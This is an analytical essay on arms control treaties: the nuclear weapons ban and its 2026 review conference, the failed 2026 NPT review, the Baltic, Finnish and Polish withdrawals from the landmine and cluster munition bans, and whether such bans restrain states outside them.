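The treaty needed fifty ratifications, from any states, to enter into force. Honduras was the fiftieth state to ratify, in October 2020, and the treaty became binding on its parties on 22 January 2021. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports that the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories in late November 2026, so at least 21 of the 122 states that voted for the text had neither signed nor joined it.

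Most parties are in Latin America, Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific. Many already belonged to regional treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of their territory, so joining changed little for their armed forces. Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where other countries tested nuclear weapons, are both parties. In Europe, the Center's March 2026 list includes only Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Malta and San Marino. No NATO member is on the list, nor are Japan, South Korea or Australia. Brazil signed on the first day but had not ratified by March 2026. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, never signed it, and joined NATO in 2024.

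### From stigma to the arsenals

Supporters did not expect the nuclear-armed states to join soon. They expected the treaty to work indirectly, through a series of steps that would all have to succeed. The treaty would stigmatize nuclear weapons, the stigma would spread to umbrella states and to investors in the companies that build the weapons, and these governments and investors would then press the nuclear-armed states to reduce their arsenals.

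The claim that a ban creates stigma rests mainly on precedent. Hardly any government now admits to having chemical or biological weapons. But the great powers joined those bans, whereas the five recognised nuclear powers hold their arsenals openly. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a taboo on use existed long before the 2017 treaty. Any stigma the treaty adds would have to be on possession and deterrence. The Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the treaty's first review conference, credits the ban with reinforcing the norms against nuclear threats, use, sharing and testing, but also lists new threats to use and test the weapons during the previous five years.

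Some early evidence suggested that umbrella states felt the pressure. Belgium, Germany and Norway sent observers to the parties' first two meetings, although NATO rejects the treaty. In Japan, demands for the government to attend grew after Nihon Hidankyo, an organisation of atomic bomb survivors, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024. But *TPNW States Confront Escalating Nuclear Dangers* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that Japan and all three NATO observers were absent when the parties met again in March 2025. A NATO diplomat told a Hiroshima newspaper that the members had consulted one another and decided not to go. Albania was the only NATO member to attend, and it left after the first day. At least while Russia was fighting in Ukraine, these governments put alliance unity ahead of domestic opinion.

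Investors are a more promising target in one respect, because a pension fund can sell its shares without consulting an alliance, and some have. Campaigners wanted the treaty to ban financing explicitly, but that proposal failed, so they have to argue that lending money to a manufacturer counts as assistance.

The last step, from pressure on allies and investors to changes in the arsenals, is the least convincing. If every European host refused to keep American nuclear weapons, the United States would have to withdraw roughly a hundred bombs, out of an arsenal of several thousand. In practice, allies have asked for more protection. In March 2025 President Emmanuel Macron said France was open to discussing extending its nuclear deterrent to European partners because they had begun to doubt the American guarantee. France has since announced an expansion of its nuclear programme, according to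 Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The Arms Control Association, which shares the treaty's goal, told the parties that the ban "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states".

### What the opponents say

The American, British and French governments said in 2017 that the treaty would not lead to "the elimination of a single nuclear weapon", because it ignored the security concerns that make states want deterrence. They have been right about the arsenals so far. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president of the General Assembly told the review conference that the total was likely to grow.

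Supporters answer that the step-by-step diplomacy these governments recommended has also failed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. This is a fair reply to those who prefer the old approach, but it does not show that the ban works or answer the objection about security. India is unlikely to disarm while Pakistan and China keep their weapons, and the ban fully binds each state once it joins, whatever its rivals do. The test ban's drafters tried to solve this problem with Article XIV, which still keeps that treaty out of force.

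Critics also say that the ban damages the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and the other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They feared that governments would put their effort into the ban instead, or leave the older treaty and claim that the ban's weaker safeguards were enough. They also objected to the ban's Article 18, which preserves a party's duties under other agreements only "where those obligations are consistent" with the ban.

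Supporters reply that the ban carries out the old promise of disarmament, and that its Article 3 forbids a party to reduce the safeguards it already accepts. The critics' fear was reasonable in 2017, but nine years later there is little sign of the damage they predicted. No state has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the ban, and that treaty's last three review conferences collapsed over other matters.

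The third objection is that stigma works unfairly, because it acts through voters, parliaments, newspapers and shareholders, which can influence the governments in Washington, London and Paris far more than those in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang. If the campaign succeeded only in democracies, authoritarian states would hold a larger share of the world's nuclear weapons. Supporters point out that authoritarian governments also care about their reputation among non-aligned countries. In 2022, after Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine, the ban's parties condemned all nuclear threats, and that November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, called such threats "inadmissible". But the parties did not name Russia, and nobody can tell how much the treaty influenced the G20's wording. Kazakhstan, a military ally of Russia, has joined the ban without any visible effect on Russian policy.

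This objection is harder to answer than the one about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The observers who faced public pressure to attend were all from democracies, and Russia and China have no comparable movement. The ban has done little to disarm the democracies either, so the imbalance would arise only if the ban became more effective.

### The two reviews of 2026

The treaty's parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa as president. They adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The declaration called on all other states to join and attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", as Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports.

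The most practical result was an agreement to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. BASIC's *Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026), a briefing by a British think tank, had called such help a key test of the treaty's progress and warned that too much attention to procedure would delay it. The parties did not agree on a trust fund to pay for the work. In 2022 they had promised to examine the idea, according to ICAN's *Vienna Declaration and Action Plan*, a summary by the main campaign group for the ban. In 2025 they asked for a report by July 2026, and in December they put off the decision again.

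UNIDIR's *Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund for the TPNW* (2026) gave the treaty's parties three options: a fund based in the secretariat, a fund for which the parties would be directly responsible, and a step-by-step approach. The parties also knew what the money was for. United Nations (2025) had reported to them that affected communities wanted medical and psychological care first, and that these communities complained that the states responsible for the tests still kept most of their medical studies secret.

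Raising the money was always going to be difficult. Article 7 gives any party that has used or tested nuclear weapons a responsibility to help, but every state known to have done so is outside the treaty, as are most of the rich countries that usually pay for such funds. The boycott could not stop the negotiations in 2017, but it limits what the parties can afford.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference had ended on 22 May without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. The treaty has 191 parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers, and 130 states attended the conference. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a draft early and cut it from 13 pages to eight. Elbahtimy (2026) writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that agreement seemed within reach until the very end.

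The draft failed mainly over a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected this language and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet saw that there was no consensus and never put the text forward, so no delegation had to block it formally. *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026) reports that the United States then proposed adopting the part about improving future reviews as a separate decision, but Russia and China objected.

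Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a pattern of review conferences deadlocking over a single regional issue. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia blocked it over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. Chatham House thinks the problem is now more serious, because several states were ready to obstruct agreement in 2026 and another dispute might have blocked the text if Iran had not. Viet had already dropped paragraphs on North Korea and the Ukrainian plant, apparently because of Russian objections.

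An agreed document would have contained little on disarmament anyway. The five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about almost everything else, but they worked together to remove specific commitments. The first draft mentioned the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START and a policy of no first use. The last draft dropped all three and called for "constructive dialogue" that could help later talks. The other states had one success, keeping a call to ratify the test ban that the United States had tried to delete. The text briefly mentioned the nuclear ban.

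One of the 2026 conferences succeeded and the other failed because of which states took part. The decision rule does not explain the difference, since both sought consensus. The United States, Russia and Iran, whose objections had caused the three Non-Proliferation Treaty reviews to fail, are all outside the ban. Iran voted for the ban's text in 2017 but never signed it. The ban's parties could agree that deterrence is a fallacy because none of them has nuclear weapons and hardly any depends on an ally's. Their declaration is good evidence that they can run and develop a treaty without the great powers, but not that they could have settled the dispute over Iran or persuaded a nuclear power to accept a deadline.

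Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's obligations remain in force despite the failure to agree on an outcome document in May. They include a duty on the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament negotiations. The five are neglecting this duty, but they have at least accepted it in law, whereas they have no obligations under the ban.

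## European withdrawals from the mine and cluster munition bans, 2024–2026

The landmine ban was a greater burden for the countries next to Russia than the nuclear weapons ban is for most of its parties. Six of today's NATO members share a land border with Russia, and by 2013 all six had given up anti-personnel mines, although Russia had not. Five of them have now left, which makes the landmine ban the best available test of whether a weapons treaty lasts when a dangerous neighbour never joins.

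Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025. SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons* describes this as the first withdrawal by any state from a humanitarian arms control treaty. On 18 March the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban treaty. Finland's prime minister announced on 1 April that his government would prepare to leave as well. Less than six months earlier, Finland had joined the other Nordic countries in urging every state to join the treaty.

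The mine ban dates below follow the UN's official notifications, as listed in the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Sources disagree on when the last two withdrawals, by Finland and Poland, took effect. SIPRI swaps their dates, and the treaty's web page on Poland gives 1 February 2026.

| State | Treaty | Joined | Notice | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 2011 | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
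| Estonia | Landmines | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | Landmines | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Landmines | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania was the only one of the five that could leave the cluster munitions ban, since the others had never joined it. *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) reports that Donald Tusk, Poland's prime minister, told parliament in March 2025 that Poland was considering withdrawing from the cluster munitions ban too. He seems to have overlooked that Poland had never joined it.

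Only five countries had left the mine ban by late November 2026. The treaty had 166 parties before they left, and Lebanon has since joined, bringing the total to the 162 reported in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The losses are small worldwide but large within NATO and the European Union. The number of parties fell from 31 to 26 among NATO's 32 members, and from 27 to 22 among the EU's 27.

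### Six months' notice, except in war

Under Article 20 of the mine ban, a party leaving the treaty must notify the other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and explain its reasons in full. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice. But if the state is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months run out, it remains bound until the conflict ends. The cluster munitions convention has the same rule. At Oslo in 1997, the United States had asked for a right to leave during a conflict.

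The drafters had a good reason to refuse, because a ban on a weapon of war is worth little if a state can drop it when war begins. But the rule gives a government that fears an attack a reason to leave in advance. If Russia had invaded Estonia in November 2025, Estonia would have had no lawful way to use anti-personnel mines until the war was over, even though it had already submitted its notice of withdrawal. According to ICDS, a defence think tank in Estonia, Russia's neighbours had seen the clause apply to Ukraine and left while they still lawfully could.

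If the treaty had let states withdraw during a war, some of the five might have waited, and might never have needed to leave. But Ukraine could then have left in 2022, so it is hard to say whether allowing wartime withdrawal would have kept more states in the treaty.

### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine ratified the mine ban in 2005. It could not withdraw while at war with Russia, so on 18 July 2025 it notified the UN that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty. Its government planned to resume its obligations when the war ended.

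Ukraine was already breaking the treaty in several ways. It had missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile, and Liang reports that about 4.3 million Soviet-era mines remained in November 2024. That month the United States announced that it would send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, which the treaty bans its parties from acquiring. The Landmine Monitor also found indications that Ukraine had laid new mines in 2024 and 2025, some apparently from drones, according to UN News (2025). The suspension would have given Ukraine a legal basis for conduct that had already begun.

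The treaty has no clause on suspension, so Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. That article lets a state suspend or leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. Ukraine argued that it had relied on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, when it gave up mines, and that Russia's invasion had destroyed this basis for its consent.

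The main reply is that the treaty was written to apply in war, so a war is hard to call unforeseen. Parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, they may not make reservations, and Article 20 expressly covers withdrawal during a conflict. ICDS accepts that any state may invoke the rule in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the International Court of Justice has recognised as customary law, but finds Ukraine's argument hard to sustain on these grounds.

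The International Campaign to Ban Landmines also argues that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention excludes the changed-circumstances rule during armed conflict. This overstates the article, which only leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects a treaty, but the case against Ukraine does not depend on this claim.

Ukraine did not attend when the treaty's parties met in Geneva in December 2025. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the parties used their final document to reject Ukraine's suspension of the treaty, affirm that the treaty does not allow it, and call on Ukraine "to further engage". They could do little else because they cannot impose penalties. A party could try to take Ukraine to court, but ICDS points out that it would first have to establish that any party may enforce the treaty, even one that has not been harmed.

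The parties were gentler about the five withdrawals, which were lawful. They expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback to the effort to get every state to join. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak. At least 22 parties had voiced deep concern earlier in the year, among them Norway, Germany, Britain and Turkey. Several of the critics are military allies of the withdrawing countries. Canada, which leads NATO's multinational force in Latvia, said it regretted the withdrawals and blamed Russia for them.

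### Whether the defenders need mines

In their joint statement, the four defence ministers said that threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased" and that they wanted their forces to have "flexibility and freedom of choice". The underlying argument is that Russia has the world's largest stockpile of anti-personnel mines and has used them on a huge scale in Ukraine, so a smaller country in its path should not deny itself the same weapon. These governments had joined the ban when a large land war in Europe seemed remote, which was no longer the case. Ukraine's foreign ministry made a similar complaint, saying that Russia's mines gave "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports.

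Minefields slow attackers and steer them into places where artillery and drones can hit them, and each wounded soldier needs others to carry him away. They rarely stop an army by themselves. The main example ICDS gives is Russia's defence in Ukraine. After Ukraine retook more than 6,000 square kilometres in fast advances in the summer and autumn of 2022, Russia built a fortified belt more than 800 kilometres long, with dense minefields in front of its trenches. The belt did much to defeat Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

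This is good evidence for minefields in general but weaker evidence for anti-personnel mines. ICDS's tactical discussion covers landmines of every kind, and the treaty has never prohibited anti-vehicle mines, so the five countries could have laid minefields against tanks without leaving it. Anti-personnel mines add protection against soldiers removing anti-tank mines by hand and against infantry attacking on foot, which Russia has relied on for many of its assaults. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, identifies new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics as the most important cause of Finland's reversal.

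Earlier assessments by the armed forces of Finland, Latvia and Estonia weakened their governments' case for leaving. In June 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, the Finnish Defence Forces did not regard anti-personnel mines as a critical and necessary capability. Latvia's army advised against withdrawal in January 2024. In December 2024 Andrus Merilo, the commander of the Estonian forces, told a parliamentary committee that there was "currently no need" to leave to defend the country, but three months later Estonia's defence minister recommended withdrawal.

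Leonīds Kalniņš, the Latvian commander, argued that modern weapons could achieve the same effect as anti-personnel mines or a greater one, that mines were only a small part of a system of obstacles, and that they did not work against mechanised infantry and heavily armed units. He also said that guarding minefields day and night in peacetime would take a lot of people. This last objection does not apply to the present plans, because the three Baltic states would lay anti-personnel mines only once hostilities had begun. The mines would go in a defensive zone up to 50 kilometres deep that the three states are building along their borders with Russia and Belarus.

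Finland's government completed a review in March 2025 but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot see why the military changed its mind. The prime minister said that Finland faced no immediate military threat and that leaving the mine ban would let it prepare in a more versatile way. Anti-personnel mines therefore seem to be a useful and cheap addition to these countries' defences, but not essential to them.

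### Harm at home and to other rules

A country that mines its borders puts its own people at risk. Ukraine's authorities estimated in February 2026 that mines and other explosives might contaminate about 132,000 square kilometres, almost a quarter of the country, according to Global Rift. In Finland, mines injured people in Lapland after the Second World War.

Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the Finnish army's inspector of engineers, answered this worry in an interview reported in Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). The army will lay no live mines in peacetime and will train with harmless devices. After a war, he said, it will know where its mines are and be able to clear them. That is believable for a minefield that soldiers lay by hand and continue to hold, but much less so if control of the ground changes, records disappear, or the enemy adds mines of its own. Self-destruct devices would reduce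 the danger, but ICDS concedes that they can never remove it.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition of mines to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the highest total since 2020. This total is not evidence of the withdrawals' effects, because Myanmar and Syria accounted for about half of it and all five withdrawing countries were bound by the ban until the last days of that year.

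Critics also fear damage to other humanitarian rules. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the ICRC, warned that the consensus against mines was starting to fracture, and Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, wrote that a 30-year norm was eroding. In reply, the ministers promised to respect the general laws of war, which, under Article 20, still bind any state that withdraws.

The order of events gives some support to the critics' fear that one withdrawal encourages others. Lithuania left the cluster munition ban first, and five withdrawals from the mine ban followed within a year. But all five governments faced the same threat from Russia, which may explain the pattern better than imitation does, and no state outside Russia's neighbourhood has followed them so far. The fear is more convincing when applied to future crises, because any government that wants to leave a humanitarian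 treaty can now cite five respectable democracies that did so with few diplomatic consequences.

### Plans to make mines again

Finland, Lithuania and Poland intend to produce anti-personnel mines. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Finland and Poland plan to make millions. Poland finished destroying its old stockpile only in April 2016.

The Finnish plan is the most detailed. The armed forces want to buy a million mines from domestic manufacturers for about €100 million, with production starting in 2028. One type would stand above the ground or hang on a tree and explode when someone pulls a tripwire, and the other would explode when stepped on. Finland had both types before it joined the ban. According to Mikkonen, about half a dozen Finnish companies have the capacity to make the mines, and the Baltic states and Poland might be interested in buying them.

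Finland has to buy anti-personnel mines from domestic producers partly because most of its partners still belong to the mine ban treaty, which bars them from making or selling the weapons. Having few foreign suppliers has slowed Finland's rearmament but not stopped it, and a Finnish production line could supply other governments that leave the treaty later.

Lithuania's deputy defence minister, Karolis Aleksa, told Reuters in 2025 that his country would order at least tens of thousands of anti-personnel mines. The Baltic Times' *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025) cites that interview and reports that the defence ministry had put off formal talks on buying or producing the mines until the withdrawal took effect. Reuters also reported that Lithuania and Finland might supply mines to Ukraine. Ukraine is still a party to the convention, so it would commit a further breach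 by accepting them.

The exits also complicate joint defence. The mine ban forbids members to help other states use mines, and it has no equivalent of Article 21 of the cluster munitions ban, which allows members to take part in joint operations with non-members. FOI expects this to be especially difficult for Finland and Sweden, because their forces work closely together and Sweden is staying in the treaty and interprets it strictly. A Swedish unit fighting in Finland might have to decide whether it may plan a defence around a Finnish minefield, or guard one.

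### Would Russian membership have kept them in?

Russia's absence from the ban cannot explain the exits by itself. Russia was already outside it when the five joined between 2003 and 2012, and they accepted that risk. Norway also borders Russia and has remained a party, although its border is under 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long. Lebanon has joined the treaty since the withdrawals began, although its neighbours Israel and Syria are outside it.

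The full-scale invasion of 2022 changed how these governments judged the risk, but it does not explain the timing either, since in 2024 the Latvian and Estonian commanders were still advising against withdrawal. Liang notes that the ministers' announcement in March 2025 followed American suggestions that the United States might attach conditions to its defence of NATO allies, and FOI lists political shifts in the United States and Finland among the causes. The ministers did not cite doubts about American help, and were unlikely to do so in public, but a country that is less sure of that help has more reason to want every weapon it can make itself.

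The withdrawing states might have left the mine ban even if Russia had been a party. Belarus is a party, and the four ministers still named it beside Russia as a source of danger. This is only partial evidence, because they probably feared Belarus mainly as a route for Russian troops, who had used it to invade Ukraine in 2022. But the ministers wanted a weapon against an invading army, and they would need it about as much whether or not that army had mines.

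Russia's conduct under other arms treaties gives little reason to think that its signature would have reassured the withdrawing states. Russia accepted the limits on mines in the CCW's amended protocol, yet it has contaminated vast areas of Ukraine with mines. In 2007 it suspended its participation in the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, and in 2023 it left that treaty, suspended its participation in New START and revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty. The United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied.

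The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best case for the other side. Russia joined it and destroyed about 40,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons under international inspection, finishing in 2017. But Britain held Russian military intelligence responsible for a 2018 nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury. Joining the treaty led Russia to give up an arsenal large enough for a war, but it did not end the country's chemical weapons programme or make Russia trustworthy.

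If a similar result for mines had eliminated Russia's stockpile, Russia would have found it harder to build the minefields of 2022 and 2023, and its neighbours would have seen less evidence of how effective mines can be. But the mine ban has no inspectors, and Ukraine has kept millions of mines for more than fifteen years after its deadline to destroy them. Trust can fail even between two members of the treaty. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their border in 2025, which Cambodia denied, and the two countries fought for four days that July.

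Russian membership would therefore probably not have prevented the withdrawals unless Russia had also destroyed its stockpile in a way its neighbours could check. Even then, those neighbours would still have faced Russia's army and had to judge whether their allies would come to their aid.

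## Whether the treaties change the conduct of states outside them

Russia stayed out of the mine ban and has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, so the ban does not stop every outsider. Supporters of bans made without the major powers expect only that most outsiders will use, make and sell less of a banned weapon than they otherwise would, because allies, buyers and voters have come to find it unacceptable. Campaigners still defend this view. Handicap International's fact sheet *Landminen im Faktencheck* lists as a myth the idea that the mine ban fails because the United States, Russia and China have not joined.

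A government can stop some of the activities of using, making, transferring and stockpiling a weapon while continuing others. The United States, for example, has kept millions of anti-personnel mines since 1997 but has laid hardly any. The fullest yearly evidence comes from the Landmine Monitor and the Cluster Munition Monitor, published by campaigners for the two bans. Their researchers rely on public information and cannot carry out inspections. They have an interest in showing that the bans work, but they also report violations by states that have joined the treaties.

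Most of the table's entries for mines come from the 2025 Landmine Monitor of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The 2026 edition lists the same five governments as users of mines, according to ABC News. Most entries for cluster munitions come from the 2026 Cluster Munition Monitor, as summarised by Human Rights Watch in *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) and by Mines Action Canada. Ukraine appears on both sides because it belongs to the mine ban but not to the cluster munitions ban.

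| Conduct | Mines: parties | Mines: outsiders | Cluster munitions: parties | Cluster munitions: outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Ukraine; Thailand accuses Cambodia | Russia, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea | None confirmed | Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran, Thailand |
| Production | Signs of manufacture in Ukraine | 12 countries listed, four apparently active | None confirmed | Evidence in nine countries |
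| Transfer | Ukraine received American mines | United States to Ukraine; Iran advertised mines for sale | None confirmed | United States to Ukraine; North Korea to Russia |
| Stockpiles | 94 states have destroyed over 55 million mines | Perhaps under 50 million mines remain | 42 states have destroyed 1.49 million munitions | Mostly secret |

No state is known to have used cluster munitions while party to the treaty banning them. The one unresolved case is in Mali, a party, where somebody used them in the north in May 2026. The monitor's researchers could not confirm who.

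States outside the cluster munitions treaty have become less restrained. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) reported new production in four countries, and a year later the number of countries was nine, including Poland and Romania. Better information may account for part of the increase, but Israel clearly reversed course. It had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped production, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026), and has since agreed to make cluster munitions for the United States. Iran repeatedly fired cluster munitions into Israel in 2026. The monitor's researchers also heard allegations, which they could not verify, that Israel, the United States or both had used them in Iran that year.

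Four of the 31 governments outside the mine ban in 2025 were laying mines. That is a small share, but most of the others were not fighting a war in which mines would have helped them. The number has also grown since 2010, when the campaigners could confirm only one government, Myanmar's, still laying mines.

Production and trade give more support to the claim that the Mine Ban Treaty influences states outside it. More than fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines, and about forty have stopped, including four outside the treaty (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States). At least nine states outside the treaty, including China, India, Pakistan and Russia, have at some point formally halted exports of some or all types. But the United States halted exports in 1992 and Russia first did so in 1994, before the treaty was adopted in 1997, so the treaty cannot have caused either halt.

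The largest reported fall in stockpiles also took place outside the mine ban. In 1999 campaigners estimated that states outside the treaty held about 160 million anti-personnel mines, and they later put the figure below 50 million. China accounts for most of the difference, because the early estimate of its stockpile was 110 million and Chinese officials later said they had fewer than five million. Nobody outside China can tell how much of that drop came from destroying mines and how much from an early estimate that was too high.

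Casualty figures are a poor guide to whether the treaties work. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured 10 per cent more people in 2025 than in 2024, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). ABC News reports that Syria's total rose by more than half because people were returning to contaminated land after the war. Many victims step on improvised mines, which are often made by armed groups that cannot join the treaty. Improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, and factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540. The factory-made total is more worrying for the ban because it had tripled since 2020. All these counts are rough. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) listed 745 casualties in Myanmar for 2025, but the final report five months later listed 1,891.

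Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025. This was nearly 240 per cent more than the year before, according to MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026), and the second-highest total since the monitor's records began, according to Humanity & Inclusion (2026). Old submunitions still cause some of these casualties, in Laos for instance. But every government that the monitor's researchers could identify as a recent user was outside the treaty, so the rise reflects the conduct of states that haven't joined.

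### American policy since 1997

The United States is the most useful case because it refused to join either ban but then followed much of both for years. Its forces last laid anti-personnel mines in large numbers in the 1991 Gulf War, and since then they are known to have used only one such munition, in Afghanistan in 2002. American factories have made none since 1997.

US presidents changed the official policy on mines far more often than the practice. In 1998 Bill Clinton pledged to join the ban by 2006 if the Pentagon found suitable alternatives. George W. Bush dropped that goal in 2004 and kept self-destructing mines, but promised to stop using longer-lasting ones after 2010, even in Korea. In 2014 Barack Obama ended production and purchases and ruled out use anywhere except Korea. The first Trump administration lifted these limits in January 2020. Joe Biden restored them in June 2022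 and again made joining the ban an eventual goal.

The practice changed in November 2024, when Biden approved anti-personnel mines for Ukraine. The United States announced two transfers by the end of the year, which the International Campaign to Ban Landmines regards as an apparent reversal of the 1992 halt on exports. In December 2025, The Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered an end to Biden's limits on use. In November 2026, campaigners did not include the United States among the governments they named as users.

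American policy on cluster munitions followed a similar course. The United States last used them on a large scale in Iraq in 2003. Since 2007 Congress has barred exports of any type that leaves more than one per cent of its submunitions unexploded. In May 2016, after Saudi Arabia had dropped American cluster bombs in Yemen, the Obama administration held up further deliveries. That August Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced that it would stop making cluster munitions and told investors that the political climate made export approvals hard to get. Neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia had joined the treaty banning these weapons, so this is among the best evidence that a ban can affect trade between states outside it.

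The restraint did not last. The Pentagon dropped its 2018 deadline for retiring unreliable types, and in July 2023 Biden waived the export limit to send Ukraine cluster artillery shells. The campaigners' 2025 monitor counted at least seven such transfers by October 2024, and some of the shells apparently crossed Germany, a party to the ban. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reports that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States, and it finds signs that the United States plans to resume its own production. In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions. The United States and Turkey have disclosed plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine.

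Biden said he decided to send Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 because it was running out of ordinary artillery shells and American stocks were low. The weapon's reputation still influenced the terms. Ukraine promised in writing not to fire cluster shells into towns and to record where it used them, so that deminers could find the duds later. When the United States later sent antipersonnel mines, American officials stressed that these models go inert within two weeks. Such conditions may have saved lives, but they did not keep either weapon out of the war.

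### The selection problem

Comparing parties with outsiders can exaggerate a treaty's effect, because the governments that join may be the ones that had already given up the weapon. Suppose 150 states join a ban and 40 do not. Ten of the members used the weapon before the ban and two use it afterwards, while eight of the outsiders use it. If members used it at the same rate as outsiders, one in five, 30 of them would be users instead of two. By this comparison the ban stopped 28 governments from using the weapon, but only eight gave it up, and some of those might have done so anyway.

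Scholars have long disagreed about whether treaties change the conduct of even the states that join them. Jana von Stein, in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), studied governments that promise the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain currency payments. Most of the promise's apparent effect disappeared once she modelled which governments choose to make it. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year by matching countries that made the promise with countries that had been similar beforehand but did not make it, and still found an effect.

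*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) pooled 224 studies and found clear benefits from treaties on trade and finance but little from those in other fields, including security and humanitarian law. Enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that seemed likely to improve the results, and neither the mine ban nor the cluster munitions ban provides penalties for states that break it. But the pooled studies mostly measure a treaty's effect on the states that join it, so they do not establish whether it influences other states.

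Studies of outsiders also lack a comparison group, because every government outside the mine ban has been exposed to the same treaty since 1997. A researcher can compare an outsider's conduct before and after that date, but wars, technology and budgets changed too. A researcher can also compare outsiders that depend heavily on parties to the treaty for trade or defence with outsiders that do not. If the stigma works through allies and buyers, the dependent outsiders should show more restraint.

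Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) is the main scholarly case for the supporters' claim. Bower, a political scientist, studied how the policies, votes and public justifications of states outside the mine ban and the International Criminal Court changed. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. He found that many of the states outside the mine ban moved towards it without accepting it. They limited exports, endorsed the goal of a ban and defended their own mines as exceptions. China abstained on the 1996 General Assembly resolution calling for a treaty but later voted for the annual resolutions supporting the treaty.

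Bower studies states outside the treaties directly, so he does not mistake the habits of willing members for an effect of the treaty. His method cannot show what those outside states would have done without a treaty, and voting for a resolution commits a government to little. The book also came out before the full-scale war in Ukraine, which put much more pressure on the restraint he describes.

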